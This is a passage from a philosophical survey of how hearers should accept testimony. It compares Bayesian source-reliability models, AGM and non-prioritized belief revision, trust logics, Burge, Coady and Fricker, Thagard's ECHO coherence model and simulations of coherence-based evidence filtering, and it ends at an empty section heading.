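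*Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, 2025) found a gap between the sources people prefer and how they use them. The study asked 465 people to investigate a warehouse fire. After an investigator called Eric reported arson, participants could choose to hear from Robert, who had read Eric's report, or Jimmy, who hadn't. The two men worked either for Eric's company or for other companies, and examined either the same evidence as Eric or different evidence.

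Most people preferred Jimmy, although this preference largely disappeared when both men came from other companies and had examined different evidence. But when participants read the reports, Jimmy's report changed their belief in arson no more than Robert's did. Whether the second investigator came from Eric's company or had examined the same evidence as Eric also made no difference. The design may explain part of this, because everyone read Robert's report first and then had to imagine not having seen it when judging Jimmy's.

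Robert also examined the evidence himself, so his report isn't just a copy. If he disagrees with Eric after reading Eric's report, he may have found a mistake in it, which Jimmy had no opportunity to do. A hearer should discount Robert's agreement more than Jimmy's, but she may have good reason to take Robert's disagreement more seriously.

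## Rules that accept new information by default

A hearer who uses Bovens and Hartmann's model needs prior probabilities, an error ratio for her sources and a threshold for belief. Few people could supply these numbers, and an older approach doesn't require them. The hearer accepts whatever she hears and only has to decide how to fit it in with what she already believes. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out this approach in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). Their theory, known as AGM after their initials, still dominates the logic of belief revision.

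### How AGM handles a report

AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that is closed under logic, meaning it contains everything its members imply. No real person believes all the consequences of her beliefs, so Isaac Levi read K as the sentences a person is committed to believing. AGM has no degrees of belief, so the Greenland listener believes that there are boar, believes that there are none, or has no view.

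The expansion of K by a sentence p is then

K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p})

where Cn stands for the logical consequences of a set. To revise K by p, she first gives up enough of K that it no longer implies not-p, and then expands by p. Logic alone doesn't determine which beliefs should go, so AGM also needs a ranking. Adam Grove pictured it as a set of nested spheres, with the possibilities that fit her present beliefs at the centre and more far-fetched ones further out. On learning p, she moves to the possibilities nearest the centre in which p is true.

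AGM has six basic postulates for a revision, written K * p. Two of them matter most for testimony:

- Success: p is in K * p.
- Vacuity: if K does not contain not-p, then K * p = K + p.

Under the vacuity rule, a listener expands her beliefs to include any report that doesn't contradict them. The report of armadillos in this Greenland valley is consistent with everything she believes about Greenland, so she accepts it at once, whoever is speaking. She must also accept what follows from it. If she believes that armadillos survive only where winters are mild, she must now believe that the valley has mild winters.

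The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls success the most controversial of the six postulates. Success makes more sense in law, and AGM grew partly out of Alchourrón and Makinson's attempt to describe changes in legal codes. When a parliament passes a statute, nobody asks whether the statute is credible before adding it to the code.

### Perfect sources, one after another

Hartmann and Bovens consider whether success might be a harmless idealization that treats all sources as perfect. When God told Abraham that Sarah would bear a child, Abraham had to believe it, however old she was. But AGM is mainly a theory of how to remove contradictions, and perfect sources never contradict one another. A defender of success therefore has to assume that earlier sources may have been wrong but that the latest one can't be. Hartmann and Bovens find this contrived, though they admit that this is a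 matter of taste.

Their other, more serious objection is that nobody can keep assuming a perfect source over a series of reports. Today's report counts as perfect, but if tomorrow's report contradicts it, we have to give up today's, even though a later report can't change whether today's source was perfect.

Suppose six newcomers visit the valley separately, and each is right 80% of the time about whether it has boar. The first five say it does and the sixth says it doesn't. A listener who started out 30% confident that there are boar should now be 99% confident. Under AGM, she believes there are none, because the sixth newcomer spoke last. The second through fifth reports didn't change her beliefs, because K already contained the claim that there are boar.

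Putting the latest report first makes sense when the world may have changed between reports, but it doesn't help when six witnesses describe the same murder. If the six visits took place in different years, the last one could well be the best guide to where the boar are now. Belief-revision theorists call changing beliefs to keep up with a changing world "updating" and have separate postulates for it.

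A defender of AGM can reply that the theory applies only after the hearer has decided to accept the report. Bovens and Hartmann describe AGM this way themselves in their 2000 paper, citing Makinson and Olsson. Both objections then lapse, since the hearer has decided to believe the report without assuming that her source is perfect, and she can change her mind later. But this means AGM doesn't cover when to believe testimony. It could still usefully supplement Bovens and Hartmann's rule, which determines whether to accept a proposition but not which beliefs to give up to make room for it. The two decisions are hard to separate completely, because hearers often reject a report on account of how much they would have to give up.

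Another way to keep the success postulate is to change what counts as the new information. The listener is certain that the newcomer said there were armadillos, so she can safely revise by "the newcomer said so". Bayesians do the same when they conditionalize on a report, so Bovens and Hartmann's model has its own success postulate for reports. In AGM, though, getting from the report to its content requires a further belief, such as "what the newcomer says about boar is true", which K either contains or doesn't.

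### Rules that let the hearer refuse

During the 1990s several logicians kept most of AGM but dropped the success postulate. Hansson (1999), in *A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision*, calls a rule "non-prioritized" if it gives new information no special priority for being new.

Makinson's own proposal, *Screened Revision* (1997), protects a core of beliefs. If the report is consistent with the core, the hearer revises as in AGM but keeps everything in the core. Otherwise she changes nothing. A more general version lets the core vary with the report, so that she might protect only the beliefs she ranks above it. Makinson had said that we might refuse a report that was "really just too far-fetched or incredible", which describes the report of armadillos well. But his screen tests only for contradiction. The report of armadillos contradicts none of the listener's beliefs, protected or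 not, so she has to accept it along with the reports of elk and boar.

Semi-revision, which Sven Ove Hansson proposed in the same year, reverses the order. The hearer adds the report first and then looks for contradictions. If she finds any, she removes the sentences she values least, which may include the report. This works only if her beliefs are a "base", a list of sentences that isn't closed under logic. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so a closed set with a contradiction in it would include every sentence, and she could no longer tell what she used to believe. Fermé and Hansson (2018), in *Belief Change*, point out that she may end up discarding both the report and its negation. That seems right when two equally good witnesses contradict each other. Since the animals cause no contradiction, semi-revision accepts all three.

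Both rules do better if the listener already believes that there are no armadillos. Hartmann and Bovens describe her as having no beliefs about Greenland's wildlife, but this is hard to reconcile with their view that belief is high confidence. If she gives armadillos a chance of 1 in 1,000, she is 99.9% confident that there are none, which is far above an 80% threshold for belief. The report then contradicts one of her beliefs, and she can refuse it by protecting that belief or by valuing it more. This doesn't help with boar, because she is only 70% confident that there are none. A report of boar therefore contradicts none of her beliefs, and under either rule she must accept it from the newcomer as readily as from the expert.

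Erik Olsson's version of semi-revision, also from 1997, replaces consistency with coherence. After adding the report, the hearer restores coherence, and she may drop a report that fits badly with her other beliefs even if it contradicts none of them. She can therefore reject the report of armadillos and accept the report of elk. Whether she accepts the report of boar depends on how much coherence she demands.

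Selective revision lets the hearer accept part of a report. Fermé (1999), in *Revising the AGM Postulates*, gives the example of a boy who tells his parent that a dinosaur has broken grandma's vase. The parent believes that the vase is broken but ignores the part about the dinosaur. A function f turns the report p into a sentence f(p), normally something that p implies, and the hearer revises by f(p) as in AGM. For example, the hearer might reduce "there are armadillos" to "there are animals". Fermé notes that a hearer can have non-logical reasons for not accepting all of a report, even when it contradicts nothing the hearer believes. Yet all three classes of selective revision for which he proves exact characterizations satisfy vacuity, so under any of them the hearer would accept the full report that there are armadillos.

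Still, selective revision lets a hearer accept part of a report, whereas under Bovens and Hartmann's rule she either accepts the reported proposition or leaves it out. If one witness says that the weapon was a carving knife and another says that it was a boning knife, the useful belief is that it was a knife. A Bayesian can calculate the probability of this weaker claim, but their rule has no step for finding it.

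Credibility-limited revision, which Hansson, Fermé, John Cantwell and Marcelo Falappa published in 2001, comes closest to the listener's reasoning. It adds a set C of credible sentences. If a report is in C, the listener revises her beliefs to include it, and otherwise she changes nothing. Fermé and Hansson give an example in which they believe Carlos when he says that he is having lunch with Miguel, but not Santiago when he says that he is having lunch with the King of Sweden and the President of the USA. Santiago's claim need not contradict anything they believe, but it is too distant from their beliefs to be credible. The listener can therefore put elk in C and leave armadillos out, but she has to put boar either in or out, since whether a claim is in C doesn't depend on who makes it.

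As long as she has no belief either way about any of the three animals, the rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | What the hearer tests | If the report fails | Elk | Boar | Armadillos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGM | Nothing | It can't fail | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Screened revision | Conflict with protected beliefs | No change | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Semi-revision | Conflict with any belief | She drops the report, some old beliefs or both | Accept | Accept | Accept |
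| Olsson's version | Coherence with her beliefs | She drops whatever spoils the coherence | Accept | Depends on the standard | Can refuse |
| Selective revision, with vacuity | How much of the report to keep | She accepts a weaker claim | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Credibility-limited revision | Whether the claim is credible | No change | Accept | Same for both speakers | Refuse |

### The limits of a credibility limit

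The usual conditions on C rule out reading it as the set of claims that a single report would make probable enough to believe. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) lists two conditions that together conflict with this reading. The first is that whatever the hearer already believes is credible, and the second is that "A or B" is credible only if A is credible or B is.

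Suppose a detective believes that one of ten guests committed the murder and has no reason to suspect any of them more than the others. "One of the ten did it" is then credible. By the condition on "or", at least one claim that names a single guest must be credible too, and since she has no reason to treat the guests differently, all ten claims are. She must therefore believe the first witness who names one of them, even though she should be only 31% confident that he is right if his error ratio is 1/4.

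Another difficulty is that refused reports have no cumulative effect. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) uses "relative success" for the principle that a hearer either accepts a report or keeps her beliefs unchanged. Six independent newcomers who all report armadillos should bring the listener to about 80% confidence. Under credibility-limited revision, however, she refuses the first report, so her beliefs don't change. Because those beliefs determine what she finds credible, she also refuses the other five reports and would still refuse the hundredth.

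Newer work relaxes this all-or-nothing treatment. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, add a middle grade of credibility. The hearer doesn't come to believe a report at this level, but she stops believing the opposite. Someone who was sure that the valley had no boar could suspend judgment after the newcomer's lecture. The Greenland listener, who had no view to begin with, would still have none. Zhang (2019), in *Choice revision*, studies a hearer who receives several sentences at once and accepts only some of them. The detective with three reports about the jacket, the knife and the stranger would then no longer have to leave one out just because it came last. The standard definition of credibility-limited revision covers no AGM operation once beliefs may be inconsistent, and Sauerwald (2024), in *Credibility-Limited Revision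 for Epistemic Spaces*, widens it to cover them all.

Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez's "improvement" operations, from 2008, are the closest these logics come to adding up weak evidence. Fermé and Hansson illustrate them with someone who sees what look like wolf tracks in her garden. She doesn't yet believe that a wolf has been there, but she ranks the idea as more plausible than before. In many versions, she comes to believe it if she gets the same information often enough. The six newcomers' reports would therefore add up, but so would six repetitions by one newcomer, because the operation takes in only what was said and not who said it.

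### Logics of trust

Hartmann and Bovens complain that in non-prioritized revision "the reliability of the sources does not enter into the model itself". This is true of the rules in the table, but Cantwell's *Resolving Conflicting Information* (1998) had already used the relative trustworthiness of sources to choose between conflicting reports, and later logicians made trust part of revision itself.

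*Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter 2014) treats trust as a step before belief revision. The hearer groups together the possible states of the world that the speaker can't tell apart. She then keeps only the part of the report that the speaker is in a position to know. If a doctor can diagnose a fever but not its cause, the hearer reduces "the patient has a fever from malaria" to "the patient has a fever". Richard Booth and Hunter developed this into a theory of trust-based revision in 2018.

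The method can reproduce all the listener's verdicts by having her trust the newcomer only about elk, the expert about elk and boar, and neither of them about armadillos. But it gives the wrong reason for rejecting the expert's report of armadillos. An expert who can recognize a boar can surely recognize an armadillo, and she rejects his report because of what he says, not because he lacks the skill. The method would also make her ignore the expert if he said that Greenland had no armadillos, because telling that there are none takes the same skill as telling that there are some.

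To compare speakers, Hunter introduces distances between states, which represent how strongly the hearer trusts a speaker to tell those states apart. When several people report at once, the hearer believes the ones she trusts most. This rule resolves conflicts between speakers but doesn't determine how strongly their agreement counts as evidence.

In these models the hearer knows in advance whom to trust and about what. In Singleton and Booth's *Who's the Expert?* (2022), she works this out herself. In their example, a blood test shows that a patient has condition X. Dr A says that a second patient also has X, and Dr B says that the second patient doesn't. The hearer then learns that Dr A had earlier said the first patient didn't have X. She now has reason to doubt Dr A's judgment about X, and so to believe Dr B about the second patient, even though the two patients' conditions are unrelated.

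Singleton and Booth's logic has sentences for "source i is an expert on p" and for "p is true as far as source i can tell". They assume that sources are honest, that experts are always right about their subject, and that a source's expertise is the same in every case. When a source reports p, the hearer learns for certain only that p is true as far as the source can tell. If p turns out to be false, the source is not an expert on p. A source who affirms p and later denies it about the same case can't be an expert on p either, but may still be one on other subjects. In the reliable-or-randomizer model, by contrast, a single contradiction destroys all trust in a witness. Singleton and Booth also require that the order of the reports make no difference, which AGM and the fixed-threshold rule don't guarantee.

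The logic implies that either there are armadillos in the valley or none of the six newcomers is an expert on armadillos. Which the listener should believe depends on how she ranks the possibilities. If she prefers to assume that as few newcomers as possible lack expertise, each additional report gives her more reason to believe there are armadillos. If she is sure from the start that none of them is an expert, their agreement gives her no evidence. On any one question, Singleton and Booth's sources are either infallible or offer no guarantee of truth, which excludes the partly reliable sources in Bovens and Hartmann's model.

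### A right to believe what people say

Tyler Burge argues in *Content Preservation* (1993) that we are entitled to accept what someone presents as true, if we understand it, unless we have stronger reasons not to. He says intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, and rational sources can generally be expected to say true things. C. A. J. Coady defends a similar position in *Testimony* (1992). He rejects Hume's view that we trust people because experience has shown that their reports usually match the facts. Coady argues that most of what we call experience is itself other people's reports, so nobody could check testimony in general without relying on it. He adds that if a community's statements never matched the facts, outsiders couldn't work out what its members were saying.

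Elizabeth Fricker replied in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that hearers don't have to show that testimony in general is reliable, so they avoid the circularity Coady described. They need grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular subject, and they can usually get them by watching for signs of insincerity or incompetence. Fricker considers it gullible to believe a speaker without doing this.

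Burge's principle resembles AGM, but it adds an exception for when the listener has stronger reasons not to accept what she is told. Her knowledge of the climate is a strong reason not to accept the report of armadillos, so she can reject it even though it contradicts nothing she believes. But to apply the principle, she must judge which reasons are stronger. With the boar, her doubts and the speaker's credentials are more evenly matched, and Burge offers no way to compare them.

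The two sides also treat several weak sources differently. On Burge's and Coady's view, if nothing counts against the first witness, the hearer may believe him without hearing the others. If she knows that the witnesses are unreliable, she has a reason to doubt each of them, and the default no longer applies. Neither philosopher's principle then settles how strongly the witnesses' agreement supports what they say. On Fricker's view, the hearer shouldn't take any of the weak witnesses at their word, because she has no grounds to trust them. She may still infer from their agreement that they are right, if she has reason to think they didn't confer. She would then be treating their statements as evidence, much as a scientist treats instrument readings, and this is how Bovens and Hartmann's hearer treats every report.

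Part of the dispute can be put into the reliable-or-randomizer model, as a question about how much trust a stranger deserves before he speaks. Take a claim with a prior probability of 0.1, randomizers who affirm half the time and a threshold of 80%. A hearer who starts out 95% sure that each stranger is reliable reaches 81% after one report. One who starts at 50% needs four. Coady's argument, if it works, shows that people's reports must match the facts fairly often. That supports the assumption that p is greater than q for most speakers, but it can't tell the hearer whether to start at 95% or 50%. (Burge might reject the translation, since he is defending a right to believe and not a probability.)

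### Rankings in place of numbers

Bovens and Hartmann concede that their model needs more information than the logical rules do. Needing less information is an advantage when one trustworthy person says something unsurprising. For example, we can believe Carlos about what he had for lunch without a prior or an error ratio.

In harder cases, credibility-limited revision saves the hearer less work than it appears to. She doesn't have to assign numbers, but she has to decide which possibilities she is willing to entertain and rank all of those by plausibility. With ten propositions, she could have to rank 1,024 possibilities, whereas Bovens and Hartmann's formula uses eleven weights.

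The logical rules handle reports that contradict the hearer's beliefs better than the fixed-threshold rule does, and selective revision lets her keep the sound part of a doubtful story. Their weakness is that a ranking can place boar ahead of armadillos and the expert ahead of the newcomer, but doesn't show by how much. The hearer needs that information to work out that two independent experts would not be enough to make her believe in the armadillos, but three would.

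## Rules that accept what is coherent or best explains the report

Someone who can't say how improbable a report is may still notice how well it fits with her other beliefs, or see an obvious reason why the speaker would say it. Several rules for accepting information rely on such judgments and don't require her to calculate joint confidence.

### Explanatory coherence

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Thagard introduced a theory of explanatory coherence, along with ECHO, a computer program that applies it. His theory treats coherence as a relation between pairs of propositions that comes mainly from explanation, whereas the measures of Shogenji and others depend only on probabilities. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives seven principles:

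- If one proposition coheres with another, the second coheres equally with the first.
- A hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and with any other hypotheses that help to explain it. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are.
- Similar hypotheses cohere if they explain similar things.
- Observations are acceptable to some degree on their own.
- Propositions that contradict each other incohere.
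- Hypotheses that separately explain the same fact also incohere, unless some explanation connects them.
- Whether a proposition is acceptable depends on how it coheres with all the others. A hypothesis that explains only a little of the relevant evidence loses credit if most of the rest has no explanation.

With testimony, the observation is that the speaker said something. The truth of what he said is a hypothesis that may explain why he said it.

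ECHO represents each proposition by a unit with an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). Coherent propositions have a link with a weight of 0.04, and incoherent ones have a link with a weight of −0.06. A special evidence unit, always at 1, has a link to every observation. The other units start at 0. In each cycle, ECHO works out a unit's net input by multiplying the activation of each linked unit by the weight of the link and adding up the results. If the net input is positive, then

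new activation = 0.95 × old activation + net input × (1 − old activation)

If the net input is negative, the last factor is (old activation + 1). Under this rule, an observation's activation rises to 0.04 after one cycle and to about 0.08 after two, when the activations of the hypotheses that explain it also begin to rise. With no other links, it would settle at 0.44. Links to rejected hypotheses can lower its activation, so ECHO may reject an observation.

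Thagard tries this on an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Mr Holmes is at work when his neighbour Watson, a practical joker, phones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. The radio then reports an earthquake, which could have set off the alarm. ECHO's result is that there was an earthquake and no burglary.

We can see how ECHO weighs Watson's testimony by counting the links that each story satisfies. A story satisfies a positive link by accepting both propositions, and a negative link by accepting one and rejecting the other. If every link counts equally, the story that Watson is joking beats the story that the alarm rang by 7 to 6. But the joking story needs two hypotheses, that Watson is joking and that there was no alarm, so ECHO halves the strength of their links. The alarm story then wins by 6 to 5.5.

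### Two witnesses in the network

Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, uses the same kind of count to defend BonJour's claim that agreement can make a story credible even if no single report does. Suppose that one witness of unknown reliability makes a report. He may be truthful (reliable and right) or misleading (unreliable and wrong). Each hypothesis explains the report and conflicts with the other, so each scores 2.

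If two witnesses make the same report, there is more to explain. The hearer also knows that they agree and that nobody has seen them in contact. The leading explanations score as follows:

| Links satisfied by | Truthful and independent | Misleading and colluding |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining each report | 2 | 2 |
| Explaining the agreement, which takes three hypotheses | 3 | 3 |
| The support those three hypotheses give one another | 3 | 3 |
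| Explaining the lack of observed contact | 1 | 0 |
| Rejecting the three opposite hypotheses | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 11 |

Poston concludes that the hearer has most reason to accept that both witnesses are truthful. But this hypothesis leads only because no one saw the witnesses in contact. If someone had seen them talking, and collusion explained this, it would lose 12 to 11.

The count also leaves out most of what Bovens and Hartmann's hearer considers. It is the same whether the witnesses report elk or armadillos. A third or tenth witness wouldn't widen the lead either, as long as the lack of contact still counted as one fact, because each new report adds equally to both sides. And one report can have a large effect even if it leaves a tie, though Poston takes the tie to show that it has none. A hearer who gave armadillos a chance of 1 in 1,000 before the report would have changed their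 mind a great deal if they then treated the presence and absence of armadillos as equally acceptable.

Poston describes two witnesses, Tim and Tam, who each toss a coin to decide what to say. Their agreement is no evidence about the facts, and the ECHO model gives this result because it includes only hypotheses about how the coins landed. The modeler has to know that truth-telling can't explain the reports. So the model still depends on information about the sources' reliability, which enters through the choice of hypotheses rather than an error ratio.

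Thagard's ECHO can also treat some explanations as stronger than others, and it can represent the fact that burglaries are more common than earthquakes by including their base rates as further hypotheses. A hearer who specifies these strengths and base rates for every source and claim supplies much the same information as a Bayesian.

Thagard's main argument for ECHO is that a Bayesian network often needs far more information than anyone has. His model of the dispute between Copernicus and Ptolemy has 143 propositions. Turning it into a Bayesian network would take 45,348 conditional probabilities, and the links in ECHO would supply only 469 of them. He concludes that probability is the right theory of knowledge for "Eternal Beings" and that the rest of us need explanations. The argument is good for large disputes but weaker for two witnesses to a murder, where Bovens and Hartmann's formula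 needs only three weights and an error ratio.

### Why did the speaker say it?

Thagard proposed in 2005 that people respond to testimony by one of two routes. They usually take the default route, accepting a claim more or less automatically, without comparing explanations of what they hear, if it is consistent with their beliefs and the source is credible. Otherwise they take the reflective route and judge the claim by its explanatory coherence with everything else they believe.

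This account explains more of the Greenland listener's verdicts than AGM does, because the speaker's credibility matters from the start. If she already believes that there are no armadillos, she takes the reflective route when she hears a report of them, whoever makes it. The newcomer's report of boar is harder to explain, because it contradicts nothing she believes. If he is credible enough for her to accept his report of elk by default, she should accept his report of boar by default too.

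*Eyewitness evaluation through inference to the best explanation* (Jellema, 2022) adapts the reflective route to criminal trials. Jellema thinks judges and jurors often trust witnesses too readily, and should save their scrutiny for contested or surprising statements and for testimony of a kind that is often mistaken, such as a bystander's identification of an attacker.

Suppose an interview report records a witness saying that a robber wore a red shirt. The witness may have seen the shirt clearly and said so, misremembered it under stress, or lied to frame someone. The person who wrote the report may also have misunderstood. Only the first explanation implies that the shirt was probably red. *Inferring and Explaining* divides this kind of explanation into two steps: the speaker says something because he believes it, and he believes it because it is true. The first step is false if the witness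 lied, and the second is false if he misremembered.

According to Jellema, the hearer should not simply believe the best explanation, but should trust the report less the more plausible alternatives there are and the more plausible each one is. The best explanation may still be improbable. If truth-telling has a probability of 0.4 and three kinds of error have a probability of 0.2 each, truth-telling is the best explanation, but the report is more likely to be false than true.

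Jellema's example of two agreeing witnesses simplifies a Dutch trial from 2015. Two men testified in return for shorter sentences. They said they had often smuggled drugs across the border with the defendant. The prosecution argued that their accounts fitted together and matched the other facts. The defence replied that the men had adjusted their stories to match each other and the case file, which would explain why they agreed in such close detail about events from years before. The prosecution pointed out that the accounts differed in places and included verifiable details that weren't in the file. The defence answered that these details were easy to guess.

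The dispute shows what explanations contribute. Nobody would think to ask whether a detail was in the case file without the idea that the men had copied from it. But to decide whom to believe, the judge also needs to know how much each fact favours one explanation over the other. We can add some invented numbers:

- At first, the judge considers honesty and collusion equally likely.
- Honest witnesses would agree this closely 10% of the time, and colluding ones 60% of the time, so the agreement divides the odds of honesty by six.
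- Honest witnesses would supply such details half the time.

If colluding witnesses would have guessed the details 5% of the time, the judge should be about 63% confident that the men were honest. If they would have guessed them 40% of the time, as the defence in effect claimed, she should be 17% confident.

Jellema accepts that this is what the method should approximate. He treats inference to the best explanation as a shortcut to the Bayesian likelihood ratio, which for a single report is 1 divided by the error ratio. The shortcut is to consider a few specific explanations and ignore the rest. An advantage is that specific explanations can be tested. If one explanation is that a witness lied about being at home because he was at the crime scene, the police can look for traces of him there. Comparing explanations may also keep people from fixing on one possibility too early.

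The drawback is that the hearer may ignore an explanation that matters. In the police line-up that Gunn and colleagues studied, for instance, someone who doesn't think of bias, or dismisses it as a poor explanation, will be far too confident when all the witnesses agree. Jellema also admits that such theories are vague about what makes an explanation good, and he doesn't try to settle this.

### Coherence as a rule of thumb

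More coherent reports aren't always more likely to be true, but a rule that relies on coherence could still work well enough in practice. *Coherence as a heuristic* (Angere, 2008) defines a degree of truth-conduciveness, which reflects how useful a coherence measure is for assigning probabilities when someone has only part of the relevant information. Angere found that when people know very little, the proposed measures are about equally good, and the prior probability of the propositions is about as good as any of them. The differences grow as people learn more. So coherence seems to work no better than prior plausibility when people know little, which is when a rule of thumb is most welcome.

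Hartmann and Trpin tested whether coherence can distinguish true sets of propositions from false ones. Their program created up to 100 possible worlds with random probabilities, chose one as the actual world, and then drew sets of propositions at random. A set counted as true only if every proposition in it was true in the actual world. They scored each coherence measure by the chance that it would rank a true set above a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

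For sets of seven propositions, their own measure had the highest average score of the four overlap measures they compared, but its lead over the second-highest was not significant. For sets of fewer than five propositions, it was not significantly better than any of the other three.

In the test, each proposition had to be positively correlated with a true piece of evidence, which guaranteed some connection with the truth. This resembles Bovens and Hartmann's requirement that sources be better than randomizers. Applying the result to rumours without such a connection would be risky.

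Hartmann and Trpin conclude in *Why Coherence Matters* (2023) that coherence is likely to be our best available guide to truth, at least when we lack more direct evidence. A hearer with several reports often has such evidence, because she has some idea how reliable her sources are.

### Refusing whatever lowers coherence

Scientists sometimes use coherence to decide whether to accept a result at all. *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry* (Trpin and Justin, 2025) gives the example of the OPERA experiment, which reported faster-than-light neutrinos. The statistics were very strong, but physicists doubted the result because it conflicted with relativity. They were right, as the error came from a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

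The other case turned out worse. In 1913 Robert Millikan published a slightly wrong value for the electron's charge because he had used an incorrect figure for the viscosity of air. Later experimenters often got better values, but physicists played these down or dismissed them as outliers, and they took decades to reach the correct figure.

To find out when such caution helps, Trpin and Justin simulated agents who learn about one of two small worlds. The simpler world is a Bayesian network with four variables: whether it is cloudy, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on and whether the grass is wet. The other, a textbook example called "Asia", has eight. The agents know which variables affect which, but they have to estimate the probabilities. In each of 50 rounds they observe 100 samples, such as a cloudy day with rain, no sprinkler and wet grass.

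Ordinary agents adopt whatever probabilities best fit the data. Filtering agents adopt these new probabilities only if the state of the world they make most probable is at least as coherent as the one that was most probable before. Otherwise, they keep their old beliefs.

In the sprinkler world, the most probable state is cloudy and rainy, with the sprinkler off and the grass wet. Its coherence by Shogenji's measure is about 2.9, where 1 means the four facts are unconnected. If random errors reverse 30% of the values an agent observes, this state is still the most probable in a large sample, but its coherence falls to about 1.2 because the errors weaken the observed connections between clouds, rain and wet grass. An agent who starts with nearly correct beliefs will therefore reject such data.

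Trpin and Justin ran each combination of settings 30 times. They measured how far an agent's final probabilities were from the true ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two match. The table shows how much closer to the truth the filtering agents ended up than the ordinary agents, and negative values mean they ended up further away. Agents with good starting beliefs began with each probability within 0.05 of its true value, and those with poor ones within 0.4.

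| Evidence | Four variables, good start | Four variables, poor start | Eight variables, good start | Eight variables, poor start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% random error | 0.59 | 0.12 | 1.43 | 0.53 |
| 5% random error | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.09 | −0.45 |
| 30% from a biased source | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| 5% from a biased source | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.46 |

The filter helped most when the evidence was poor and the agents' beliefs were already good. When there was little random error, the filter made hardly any difference to agents who started with good beliefs, and it kept the others from correcting their mistakes. The results were similar when the four-variable simulation ran for 500 rounds, but the filter was slightly less useful when the agents had fewer samples.

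The biased samples came from a second network with some altered probabilities, as if a sprinkler company were playing down how often rain wets the grass. In an earlier version of the study, *Coherence-Based Evidence Filtering*, Justin and Trpin suggested that the filter fails against bias because a biased source can offer a consistently more coherent picture than the truth. In the later version, they made the biased network less coherent than the true one, and the filter still did harm. In at least one run, a filtering agent moved away from the truth while an ordinary agent in the same situation moved towards it.

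They conclude that the filter can let in biased evidence and keep out good evidence. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the biased network may have differed too little from the truth to mislead even the ordinary agents much. The filter did about the same harm whether 5% or 30% of the samples were biased, and this was close to the harm it did with 5% random error. If so, the filter would have had little to protect against, and its main effect would have been to slow learning. A source with a larger bias would be a better test.

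### When the false story is more coherent

In *Coherentist Echo Chambers*, Justin and Trpin (2025) used the four-variable world to study whether coherence-based reasoning could turn a group from an epistemic bubble into an echo chamber without anyone intending it. They take this distinction from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. People in a bubble lack some relevant sources, while people in an echo chamber distrust outside sources, so hearing from them doesn't help.

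Each group had ten agents, of whom two, five or eight used the filter. All ten agents started with the beliefs of a false source and shared their samples with some or all of the others. At first every sample came from the false source. The chance of a sample coming from that source fell by one percentage point per round, so from round 100 onwards all the evidence was accurate. The simulation ran to round 300.

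The ordinary agents reliably came to hold accurate beliefs. The filtering agents, on average, kept inaccurate ones, which changed little after round 100. Their final distance from the truth averaged between 0.35 and 0.71, depending on the settings. It was lowest with Shogenji's measure, and usually lower when every agent could share with all the others.

Justin and Trpin built the false source to be more coherent than the truth by all three measures in the study, which largely determines the result. A filtering agent never accepts a drop in coherence, so if she starts with false beliefs that are more coherent than the truth, she can never adopt the true ones, however much evidence she gets. This follows from the rule itself, and the simulation shows how far from the truth such agents end up.

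Justin and Trpin acknowledge this limitation and say they still need to test a less coherent false source. They defend their choice by pointing out that conspiracy theories are often simpler and more coherent than the truth. This is plausible for conspiracy theories, and for witnesses who have agreed on a story. Justin and Trpin claim only to have found a possible way for echo chambers to form, not to have explained why real people persist in false beliefs.

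### Does the filter ignore evidence?

One objection to the filter is that it throws away evidence. Rudolf Carnap and I. J. Good defended the principle of total evidence, which requires people to use all the evidence they have. Trpin and Justin reply that their agents don't know which samples are accurate, so the filter can be seen as a way to decide what counts as evidence. They also describe a drop in coherence as evidence about the evidence, since it suggests that something may have gone wrong even if nobody can say what.

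With testimony, a hearer can do something simpler: keep every report as evidence, without accepting what it says, and give less weight to reports from poor sources. The ordinary agents in the simulations instead treat every sample as correct, even when 30% of the values are wrong.

An agent who knew the error rate could do much better. With 30% random error, for example, the sprinkler would seem to be on in 42% of a large number of samples. If s is the true proportion, then 0.42 = 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s), which gives the correct value of 0.30. The simulations therefore show that the filter can beat gullibility, but not that it can beat an agent who allows for errors. The filter is most attractive when the agent suspects many errors but has no idea how common they are.

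A filtering agent also never reconsiders a batch of evidence it has refused, so weak reports that arrive one at a time may never gather enough support to be accepted, however many there are. Credibility-limited revision has the same fault. ECHO is more flexible because it can restore a rejected observation if later hypotheses explain it well.

The physicists' doubts about the neutrinos can also be explained without a filter. Suppose a physicist gives faster-than-light neutrinos a prior probability of one in a million, and thinks a hidden fault would produce such a result in one experiment out of 1,000. After the result, she should give them a probability of about one in 1,000 and be almost certain there is a fault. She has taken the result into account, and now has good reason to check the cables. The same reasoning explains why physicists readily accepted the discovery of the Higgs boson,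 even though it was statistically weaker than the neutrino result, as Justin and Trpin note. Established theory had predicted the Higgs boson, so its prior probability was much higher.

The physicists who came after Millikan were more like the simulated agents with little random error and a poor starting point, whom the filter harmed most. A single measurement that disagreed with his was a reason to look for a mistake in either experiment. As more measurements disagreed with Millikan's in the same direction, an error in his work became the better explanation. Physicists who had dismissed the earlier measurements as outliers were in a poor position to notice the pattern.

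## Rules that replace the fixed threshold

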